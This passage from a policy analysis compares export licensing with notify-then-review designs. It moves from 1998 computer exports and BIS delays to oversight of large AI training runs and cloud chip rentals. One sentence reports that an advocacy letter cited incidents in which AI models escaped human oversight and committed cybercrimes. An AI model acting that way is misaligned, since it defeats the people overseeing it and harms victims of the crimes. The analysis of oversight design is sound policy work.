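BIS reports that licences took an average of 62 days in 2025 and 60 in 2024. In fiscal year 2023, the average was 38 days, and BIS handled 37,943 applications, about a quarter more than in 2025 (Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025)). The regulations give other agencies 30 days to make a recommendation and require BIS to decide a case, or refer it to the President, within 90 days.

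Exporters of advanced technology report much longer waits. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington research institute CSIS, covered 31 firms between January and March 2026. More than half said their reviews averaged over 180 days. The median was 210 days among the 20 firms that listed China as a main market, and 135 among seven that didn't.

Both sets of figures can be right. BIS's average covers all kinds of goods and destinations, while two-thirds of the firms surveyed were in the semiconductor industry. CSIS also warns that firms with bad experiences were more likely to answer. BIS's average also includes only applications it has processed, so a case that has been waiting for a year doesn't raise the average until BIS finishes processing it. If an agency decided 90 easy cases in 30 days each and left ten hard ones pending, it would report an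 average of 30 days.

The saving from notices depends heavily on which of these figures applies. The table repeats the calculation for the 938 sales.

| Time for a licence | Licence for every sale | Notices, 10-day window | Notices, 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 days (2023 average) | 35,644 | 13,218 | 31,978 |
| 62 days (2025 average) | 58,156 | 15,642 | 34,402 |
| 90 days (1998 assumption) | 84,420 | 18,470 | 37,230 |
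| 210 days (surveyed firms selling to China) | 196,980 | 30,590 | 49,350 |

If licences took 38 days, a 30-day notice rule would save exporters only a tenth of the waiting, and officials would lose the supporting documents and the power to set conditions. In the first quarter of 2026, Britain closed 66 percent of the standard individual licence applications in its newer case system within 20 working days, according to the government's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026). That is about four weeks, so most of those exporters would gain nothing from a 30-day notice rule. Much of the case for notices is that licensing is slow, which a government could also fix by licensing faster.

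That may be difficult in Washington now. One current and two former BIS employees told NPR that the under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, personally screens every application because he fears a wrong decision (WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026)). At the 2025 volume, he would screen about 120 applications per working day, or one every four minutes. A Commerce spokesperson said in August 2025 that BIS would "no longer rubber-stamp" applications that raised serious security questions. The bureau has also lost staff through buyouts and resignations, according to Malay Mail's sources, and GAO found that it last did bureau-wide workforce planning in 2016.

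### How much harm would cancel the saving

To compare delay with harm, we need to put a price on each day of delay. The eight escalated sales that Commerce approved in fiscal year 1998 were worth $1.5 million, or about $190,000 each. At 10 percent annual interest, delaying a $190,000 sale costs about $52 a day. Doubling that to allow for storage and late-delivery penalties gives roughly $100 a day, so the 65,950 days saved are worth about $6.6 million.

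Licensing officers would also miss some risky buyers, so only the extra misses under the notice rule count against it. The table gives the harm per missed risky sale at which the two designs cost the same.

| Extra risky sales missed | Break-even harm each, 10-day window | Break-even harm each, 30-day window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.6 million | $4.7 million |
| 5 | $1.3 million | $940,000 |
| 20 | $330,000 | $236,000 |
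| 50 | $132,000 | $94,000 |

In the two invented regimes described earlier, reviewers released five risky sales in the safer one and 113 in the more dangerous one. If a full licence review would have caught 40 percent of these, the notice rule missed two extra sales in the first regime and 45 in the second. Licensing every sale would then be worthwhile if each extra miss did more than $3.3 million of harm in the first regime, or about $147,000 in the second. A government that doesn't know its detection rate can't tell which threshold applies.

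The harm from one computer is even harder to estimate. In September 1998, GAO reported on an Energy Department study of how faster computers could help foreign nuclear weapons programmes. It found that India and Pakistan might make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS because their nuclear tests that May had given them data. According to the study, fast computers were likely to help China's programme most. Reinsch told the 1999 hearing that the United States had designed its own arsenal on machines below 1,000 MTOPS, and that software, experience and test data mattered more than speed. Test data is important in both accounts, so a computer sold to an experienced weapons laboratory probably does more harm than the same machine sold to a beginner.

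The same arithmetic applies to a single sale. Licensing adds about 70 days to the average wait, which costs $7,000. Suppose a licence review is 30 percentage points more likely to catch a risky buyer. If a miss does $10 million of harm, the licence is worth its cost when more than about one buyer in 430 is risky. If a miss does only $100,000 of harm, nearly one buyer in four would have to be risky.

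The case for requiring a licence is stronger when a transfer could do irreversible harm, because officials can't undo a mistaken approval when better information arrives. If they hold back a harmless process recipe for three months, the exporter loses three months, but they can never recover a recipe that has reached a missile programme. The case is weaker for a computer that needs spare parts and software updates, because officials may still be able to cut those off after the transfer.

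When the risk is low enough, even a ten-day wait costs more than the harm it prevents. If one buyer in 10,000 is risky and a miss does $1 million of harm, the expected harm is $100 per sale, while the wait costs the exporter $1,000. Reporting after shipment is better in such cases, and it still lets officials notice if a harmless category becomes dangerous.

### What exporters lose

The estimate of $100 a day leaves out orders that customers cancel because they won't wait. If customers had canceled one order in ten because of a 90-day wait, American firms would have lost about 94 sales worth $18 million. At a 20 percent profit margin, that is $3.6 million in lost profit, which would raise the break-even harm for each of five missed sales from $1.3 million to about $2 million.

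Whether customers leave depends on whether they can buy elsewhere. Dan Hoydysh, speaking for the computer industry in 1999, said foreign manufacturers would sell over one million of the five million comparable machines expected in 2000. Reinsch counted more than 120 computer makers outside the United States, 28 of them in countries outside the main multilateral agreement on such exports. These figures show that foreign firms could make computers, but not that they were taking American sales in tier 3.

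GAO had asked about those sales a year earlier. American manufacturers reported losing none to foreign vendors in tier 3 countries, and their overseas subsidiaries did not claim to be losing any because of delays from export rules. Only one foreign competitor, a German company, reported specific tier 3 sales, and those were few. This is good evidence against the industry's claim about the 1998 market, but weaker evidence about the effect of licensing every transfer, because for most of the preceding two years exporters had needed no licence to sell computers below 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers. Reinsch argued that foreign firms stayed out of the market because they couldn't match American prices, and would enter it if controls kept American firms out.

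More recent surveys do report lost sales. In the CSIS survey, 54 percent of respondents had lost business because of licensing delays, and 88 percent said foreign competitors made comparable products. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) presents a July survey of 31 companies by the US-China Business Council, which represents American firms trading with China. In that survey, 73 percent had lost sales to Chinese competitors and 36 percent had lost at least tens of millions of dollars. All the percentages in that group of questions are multiples of one eleventh, so probably only 11 firms answered. Companies that want faster licences also have a reason to overstate their losses. The surveys are convincing evidence that delays cost some firms a lot of money, but they can't establish the total.

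Uncertainty about timing harms exporters in addition to the delay itself. A sales manager can plan around a wait of exactly 60 days more easily than one that might last 20 days or 300. Some firms told CSIS that they had stopped pursuing certain business because they couldn't predict the timing, and several had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn where an application stood, which small exporters can't easily do. A notice rule with a deadline spares most exporters this uncertainty, although those whose notices are escalated still join the licence queue.

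### What officials gain from seeing every sale

The main security argument for notices in 1999 was that they let the government see who was buying. Under self-judgement, the government learned of computer sales to Russia's weapons laboratories when a Russian minister announced them. Once the notice rule took effect, the agencies could check the name of every buyer exporters reported against intelligence before shipment, and search the names again years later. If an exporter falsely described its customer, the notice was also evidence against the exporter.

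Only the chance to stop a sale justifies making exporters wait ten days, though, because a report after shipment gives officials a similar list. That list is also more accurate for enforcement, since it leaves out the many notified deals that never closed. Commerce kept separate records of computers actually shipped so that its inspectors would not look for machines that had never left the factory.

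Milhollin argued that stopping these sales cost the sellers very little. Digital Equipment Corporation wanted to sell a $250,000 computer to India's Nuclear Power Corporation and a $348,000 one to China's Harbin Institute of Technology. Compaq, which had since bought Digital, had annual revenue of $31 billion. Two blocked sales by Sun Microsystems were worth $52,000 in total. These sums were trivial for such companies, but Milhollin chose the most suspicious buyers as his examples. Hoydysh replied that tier 3 countries bought up to 15 percent of some companies' products and that the market was growing fast.

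Licensing gives officials the power to bargain over terms, which neither notices nor reports provide. Commerce attached conditions to each of the 16 escalated sales it approved, but could not attach any to the 828 it released.

### Ways to review fewer sales

Governments can also reduce waits by approving trusted buyers in advance. Under the American validated end-user programme, BIS certifies a foreign company once, and exporters can then ship it certain items without individual licences. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that BIS extended the programme to data centres in October 2024, provided that the host government gave assurances about the technology's security.

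Pre-approving buyers would have helped a licensing system far more than a notice system. If 600 of the 938 sales had gone to approved buyers and the other 338 had all needed licences, exporters would have waited a total of 30,420 days. That is less than the 37,230 days under a 30-day notice rule covering all buyers, and every unfamiliar buyer would have received a full review. The calculation leaves out the time needed to vet buyers for pre-approval, and vetting is worthwhile only for those who order often.

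A buyer, or the government's view of it, can change after approval. In September 2025 BIS revoked validated end-user authorisations in China, and it now requires licences for equipment going to Korean- and Taiwanese-owned chip factories there. BIS called the earlier permission a loophole. Revocation stops future deliveries but doesn't remove machines already installed.

Exempting repeat customers is simpler, but it requires the agencies to agree on who is safe. Reinsch complained that inspectors had to return to the same harmless institutions, such as a bank and a phone company, whenever they bought another computer. But the arms control agency had objected to 29 sales to Chinese telecommunications buyers because of their ties to the army. An exemption should therefore expire after a year or two, end if the customer changes owner, and limit how much the customer can buy in total. The AI Diffusion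 Rule of January 2025 set such a limit, allowing each recipient chips with a combined total processing performance of 26.9 million a year without a licence, or about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips (Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025)). BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

The replacement requires licences for some transfers and reports for others, depending on risk. Certain advanced chips need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Companies headquartered in the United States do not need a licence in those countries if they meet reporting requirements, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS keeps a record of these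 companies' chips without making them wait for a licence, on the assumption that an American headquarters makes diversion less likely.

Random sampling suits sales that are nearly all harmless. Out of 300 such sales, officials could hold one in ten for a ten-day review and release the rest on the day of notice, which would spare exporters a total of 2,700 days of waiting. But reviewers who recognise 70 percent of risky buyers would then stop only 7 percent of them, so sampling is a poor choice where a single miss does great harm. It works better as a way to check whether a category is as safe as officials believe.

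Officials also have to choose the sample themselves. Reinsch told the committee that the law required Commerce to ask China for a visit to every computer. China could plausibly say it lacked the time and money for all of them, so it chose which machines the inspectors saw. He argued that if Commerce had asked for only a few visits, it could have learned something from a refusal.

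## Applying the design to large AI training runs

Export controls on computers and chips cover the machines that could do dangerous calculations. Since 2023, several governments have also asked developers to report one kind of calculation itself, the training of their largest AI models.

In a training run, a computer adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. To train a language model, the computer gives it a passage of text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or word fragment) with the actual one, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for trillions of tokens in a first stage called pre-training. Developers then usually train the model further on selected examples and through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

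The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. As a rule of thumb, pre-training takes six operations per weight per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those weights count. MTOPS and TPP measure a machine's speed, but FLOP counts the operations it has performed, so a slow cluster can pass a FLOP threshold if it runs long enough.

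### No buyer, no shipment and no licence

Reviewers in 1998 could check the buyer named in a notice against their intelligence files. A company that trains a model in its own country has no buyer yet, and officials already know the company. They need to know what the finished model will be able to do, such as whether it could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Before training, even the developer can only guess. Reviewers would have to test the model and inspect the developer's security, and intelligence on foreign buyers would help them little.

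A large training run can lead to harm without anything crossing a border, because a thief could copy the weights or the model could misbehave on the developer's own network. The step most like an export comes later, when the developer sends the weights abroad or lets foreigners use the model.

The largest gap is that no American law requires a licence to train a model. When an agency objected to a computer export notice, the objection triggered a licence requirement that already existed in the export rules. An agency alarmed by a report of a training run would have no such requirement to trigger.

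In June 2026, three days after the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 worldwide, the Commerce Department improvised a licence requirement for two finished models. It sent Anthropic an inform notice requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that an American company had warned officials of a way around the safeguards that block the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Commerce lifted the requirement on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

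This escalation came without a notice or a review window. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The letter's legal basis is also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who types a question never sees the weights or the source code, so the developer has probably not released any technology. Mayer Brown adds that BIS had said in three published opinions that using software remotely is not an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal theory plausible on its face but thought it fitted the weights better than ordinary use of the model.

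Even if the courts accept the broadest version of this theory, it covers only access by foreigners. Commerce could use it to disrupt a developer with foreign employees, but an American company that employs only citizens could still train any model.

### What developers have to report

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), told the Commerce Department to collect reports on planned and current training of powerful models, including the developer's security measures and safety test results. Until Commerce wrote its own criteria, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University points out that the authority for these reports came from the Defense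 Production Act, a Cold War law for securing the nation's defence. The order let officials gather information but gave them no power to stop a training run.

Commerce proposed a permanent version in September 2024. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024) would have required developers to e-mail the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) each quarter, listing any run above 10²⁶ operations that they were conducting or planned within six months. BIS would then have sent questions about security, ownership of the weights and safety tests. Developers would have had 30 days to answer, and seven more for each follow-up question. BIS said it needed the answers to make sure that such models were reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and were hard for adversaries to misuse. The proposal didn't say what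 BIS could do about a bad answer.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, and Commerce never finalised the proposal. His order of June 2026 created a voluntary review instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that developers are asked to give the government 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive it. The review depends on the model's hacking ability rather than on FLOP. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or preclearance for new models, according to a clause quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

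The European Union has the strongest duty now in force. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that level or learning that the model will. The developer may argue in the notice that its model is an exception. If it doesn't, or if the Commission disagrees, it must test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model, order changes, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the developer does not have to wait for an answer before training or releasing the model.

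California's law, in force since January 2026, doesn't require developers to notify the state before or during training. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when they release one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety procedures and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In both states, developers must report serious incidents soon after they happen, and officials can seek fines for violations.

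| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does a government review follow? | What officials may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | Not required | Collect information |
| US proposal, 2024 | Never final | Written questions | Demand complete answers |
| US order, 2026 | In force, voluntary | Up to 30 days of tests before wider release | Ask for changes |
| EU AI Act | In force | Only if the Commission chooses | Order changes, restrict or withdraw the model, fine |
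| California | In force | No | Seek fines |
| New York | From 1 January 2027 | No | Seek fines |

None of these is a full notify-then-review regime. The EU rule requires notice and grants strong powers but has no waiting period. The 2026 American order sets a fixed-length window, but participation is voluntary for developers.

### A run can end before the review does

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so assume the cluster achieves 40 percent of its maximum, or 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would then take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If officials receive a notice on the day training starts and have 30 days to review it, their deadline falls a day after the run ends.

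The assumed cluster is not unusual. Its theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second equals the threshold above which the 2024 proposal would have required a developer to report a cluster. The run would take 145 days with 20,000 such chips and less than ten days with 300,000.

Quarterly reports could have arrived even later. If the developer decided on 20 April to start the run on 1 May, training would end around 30 May, but the next notice under the U.S. Department of Commerce proposal would not be due until 15 July. If BIS sent its questions that day, it might not get answers until 14 August, eleven weeks after training ended. A developer that had settled its plans by 15 April would have had to report them in that day's notice. The proposal therefore gave little warning of hurried projects, although it gave good warning of slower, more orderly ones.

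The European notification deadline has a similar weakness if a developer claims it did not expect to pass the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The cluster passes that threshold on the third day, and two weeks later, when notice is due, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is already 58 percent complete. The Act tries to prevent this by starting the two-week period when the developer knows that the model will pass the threshold. According to its preamble, developers can know this before training ends because they allocate computing power in advance.

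Governments could ask for a notice at three different points.

| Time of notice | What officials can examine | What they can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned size, security, safety plans | The whole run |
| At checkpoints | A partly trained model | The rest of the run |
| Before release | The finished model and its safeguards | Public use, though not earlier theft or internal misuse |

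A notice before training need not delay the developer, who takes months to assemble a cluster of this size and could file 30 days before it is ready. However, officials would have little to examine. They could reasonably object that the developer hasn't secured the weights against theft, but they would have no evidence about what the model could do.

Developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, in case a machine fails. Officials could test a checkpoint for dangerous abilities. If training had to stop during the tests, the idle cluster would cost $4.8 million a day at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, so a ten-day pause would cost up to $48 million unless the developer had other work for the chips. If training continued, the developer would add about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in ten days, a third of the whole run, and the test results would apply to an outdated model.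 Some abilities would also not yet show, because the developer would have done only part of the reinforcement learning, or none.

A review before release is the easiest to schedule. Its deadline depends on the release date, so a faster cluster doesn't shorten the review. Its length still has to be negotiated. The White House's May 2026 draft allowed up to 90 days, some in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order set 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

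But a developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a review that begins only when the developer announces a release date would miss this period. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate in a letter for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. They cited that summer's incidents, in which AI models had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. Officials could cover most of the period of internal use by starting the review when the developer first wants to let the finished model run code or use the internet on its own.

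### What a FLOP threshold misses

A FLOP threshold is attractive because a developer can calculate the size of a planned run in advance, when there is no model whose abilities it could test. But FLOP is an increasingly poor measure of those abilities, partly for the same reasons that the computer thresholds became outdated after 1998.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that the computation needed for a given level of language ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train at the start of 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ at the start of 2027. A developer could then match the earlier model with a run that needs no report in America and is just large enough to need one in Europe.

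A strong model can fall far below the thresholds. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the leading openly downloadable models of 2025. According to Moonshot's published figures, it uses 32 billion weights for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than a third of the European threshold and about 3% of the American one. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less computation to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, an older and generally weaker model.

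Part of the explanation for GPT-5 is that developers now do more work after pre-training. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its own chart showed roughly as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Whether such a model passes the threshold depends on whether the law adds the two stages together. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and 5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total exceeds 10²⁶, but neither stage does alone. The 2024 proposal counted reinforcement learning as training but applied its threshold to "any AI model training run", so a developer might have argued that it had carried out two smaller runs. The EU and California add the stages together. So does the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. Its definition covers the original run and "any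 subsequent substantial modification", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office.

None of these laws counts the computation a model uses when it answers questions. Many models do better on hard problems when they reason for longer, so a customer with enough chips can get better answers from a model that was too small to require reporting.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a powerful model's answers to a huge number of questions, is harder to deal with. If the smaller model has 30 billion weights and learns from two trillion tokens of answers, its training takes 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half a percent of the American threshold. The EU also counts the computation used to generate the answers, but not the computation used to train the powerful model. Counting that too would make little sense for a student who distils a public model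 to run on a laptop. But Harvard Law Review notes that Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities through distillation.

A developer could also split a run on purpose by training to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, saving the weights, and having a sister company continue with another 6 × 10²⁵. To prevent this, a law has to count compute per model rather than per run or per company, so that anyone who starts from existing weights must include the compute already used to train them. This works if the second developer knows how much compute that was. Someone who downloads the weights from the internet may have to rely on whatever the first developer published.

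Legislators have tried several ways to keep thresholds current. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill in the U.S. Congress that did not pass, would have set an initial threshold of 10²⁶ operations and required Commerce to recommend changes at least every two years, based on what models could do. A 2025 bill for Energy Department safety tests used the same number, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce official raise the threshold by rule, but its summary mentions no power to lower it. Raising it would spare ordinary developers as large runs become common, but efficiency gains are a reason to lower it.

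The alternative is to define covered models by ability, as the June 2026 order does. This deals with efficiency, distillation and split runs together. But officials can measure ability only in a model that exists, so they can't use it to decide which developers must file a notice before training. The administration has also classified the threshold, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) says officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Exporters in 1998, by contrast, could look up the 2,000 MTOPS threshold in the Federal Register. Companies have been asking for early clarity on whether their models are likely to be covered.

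The two kinds of threshold work better together. A FLOP threshold can determine when large developers should file a notice before training, and ability tests can then show which models need a closer look before release. A model trained below the FLOP threshold would still need that closer look if tests showed it was dangerous, but someone would first have to think to test it.

### Twenty notices are too few for a rate

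Only a few companies can afford runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. If ten developers each reported two runs a year and officials escalated two of the 20 notices, the escalation rate would be 10 percent. That is close to the 10.8 percent for computers in 1998, but far less certain because it is based on only 20 notices.

If officials escalated two of 20 notices in a year, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true escalation rate would run from about 1 to 32 percent. At a true rate of 1.2 percent, they would escalate two or more in about one year in forty, and at 31.7 percent they would escalate two or fewer equally rarely. For 101 escalations in 938 notices, the same method gives about 9 to 13 percent. If officials escalated none of 20 notices, the interval would still extend up to 17 percent.

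Changes between years mean just as little. If the escalation rate stayed at 10 percent, officials would have a 12 percent chance of escalating no notices in a given year and a 13 percent chance of escalating four or more. A newspaper could mistake such swings for changes in scrutiny. The real uncertainty is larger because these calculations assume that notices are independent, and two runs by the same company probably share staff, methods and security flaws.

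Estimating what share of dangerous runs officials catch is even harder. If three of the 20 are dangerous and officials escalate two of them, the estimated detection rate is 67 percent, with a confidence interval from 9 to 99 percent. Collecting enough cases would take many years, and by then the models would be very different.

One great advantage of having few notices is that reviewers can spend more time on each. The two full-time reviewers imagined earlier had four hours for each computer notice. With 20 notices a year, they would have 168 hours for each, or more than four working weeks. Officials could investigate every run fully instead of sampling the ones they released. Readers would learn much more from short accounts of each case than from a percentage, so officials could also publish, after a delay, what they tested, what they found and what the developer changed.

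Planted notices would not work for large training runs, since everyone in the field knows who owns the large clusters. An outside inspector could instead train a small model to have a hidden dangerous ability and see whether the government's testers find it. That would at least measure how good the tests are, although an ability planted deliberately may be easier to find than one that developed by accident.

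### Whether officials should be able to stop a model

People who want binding review point to the developers' conflict of interest. A company that has spent $140 million on a run, roughly the cost of the 29-day example, has a strong incentive to believe that the result is safe. The ARI letter argues that companies disclose only what they choose to when openness is voluntary, and it asks for compulsory standards and independent audits. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would go further. Their bill, introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

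The FRONTIER Act would create an emergency power instead of a licence. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning roughly 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. Under the computer regime, by contrast, the exporter had to win approval after an objection, and the block had no end date.

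The bill lets officials stop a training run, but they may not know that one is under way. Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists provisions for registration of large developers, yearly audits, incident reports and public reports at release, but none for notice of planned training. A 29-day run could begin and end between two audits. The largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have an independent assessor with access to their records at any time. The assessor would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. For other developers, requiring a brief notice before training would add little burden and give officials a better chance of using the emergency power in time.

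Anthropic has pitched lawmakers a weaker version, in which only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model and only a federal judge could order it, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Requiring a judge's order protects developers from a hostile official, but the judge may need days to understand the evidence while the model keeps running.

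The main objection to any such power is that it would slow American companies while foreign rivals carry on. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces" and has encouraged the industry to police itself. The objection is weak against a notice filed while the cluster is being built, because the notice delays nobody. It is stronger against pauses during training, which could cost millions of dollars a day for a risk that turns out not to exist. An American rule would also do nothing about a dangerous model trained in China. The EU's rule covers foreign developers only if they sell in Europe.

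Others fear that officials would use the power against companies they dislike, and the June 2026 letter gives them good reason. Rozenshtein notes that the government had already tried to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. *Fable's Return and Fallout* warns of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the process until only a few models get through, and argues that any intervention should at least be predictable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to be able to block dangerous models but asks for protection against political favouritism.

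But these critics are describing what happened when Commerce acted under general export powers, with no published standard and no deadline for its decision. A specific statute that defined the risk, put the burden of proof on the government and let orders expire would leave less room for favouritism. Rozenshtein similarly concludes that Congress must provide standards and a defined process if Washington wants to switch models on and off.

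Officials would also hold valuable secrets, and the Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems full of sensitive model details could attract attackers. A notice before training could avoid most of this risk by giving only the run's planned size, dates and location and a summary of its security. Officials could test the finished model on the developer's machines, so the government would never need a copy of the weights.

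Congress has not settled any of these questions. In September 2026 senators were negotiating a draft that would have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and plan to try again, but AP expects this to be difficult, partly because Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry (AP, 2026, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*).

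## Applying the design to cloud customers

A company that cannot buy an advanced chip may still be able to rent one. Cloud providers sell time by the hour on chips in their data centres. The customer uploads its program and data over the internet and downloads the results, which can include the weights of a new model. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes the basic case, in which a customer in a restricted country rents the computing power of an American chip that is lawfully in an overseas data centre and never moves. That customer can train the same model as if it owned the chip, for as long as it pays.

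Chinese companies turned to renting computing power after the United States restricted chip sales. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of the most advanced AI chips, as data centres there began selling computing power to China. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal described one such arrangement. An Indonesian telecoms company had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was to use in a Jakarta data centre.

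Officials can cut off a rented chip far more easily than they can recover an exported one. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) makes this point, arguing that governments could control how much computing power a customer gets and suspend access at any time. The 1998 reviewers had to decide before shipment because they could not get the machine back. If officials allow a cloud customer access by mistake, they can suspend it the next day, although they can't recover a model the customer has already downloaded.

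### Whether renting counts as an export

For years, BIS held that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. It gave this advice in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. In October 2023 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether a Chinese company that only rented the chips was such an entity.

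In guidance issued in May 2025, BIS warned that a company might need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knew that the provider would use the chips to train an AI model for a Chinese party, and that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The same applied to Americans who supported such training. The guidance applied the catch-all control to rented computers, so a provider that trained a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer needed no licence under it.

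The rules changed on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows the data centre will give companies from China or the other restricted countries access to more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP). That is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to TechCrunch, as relayed by The Vanguard USA. The INF Tech arrangement would have been roughly seven times this threshold.

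The rule also applies to chips already installed. If a foreign data centre starts serving restricted customers above the limit, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs a licence even though nobody has moved the chip. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Six months earlier, BIS had told bona fide data centre operators that they could keep using their chips until further notice.

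BIS now also maintains that the 2023 rule already covered some rentals, requiring a supplier to have a licence if a Chinese company was the main remote user, taking more than half of a data centre's computing power. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* treats this as a ban announced three years late, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier deals contestable. Nvidia has told customers that it won't sell to companies that rent more than half of their processors to Chinese firms, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. But a share of a data centre is a poor measure of risk, because a Chinese company could rent 50,000 chips in a data centre with 100,000 without exceeding half.

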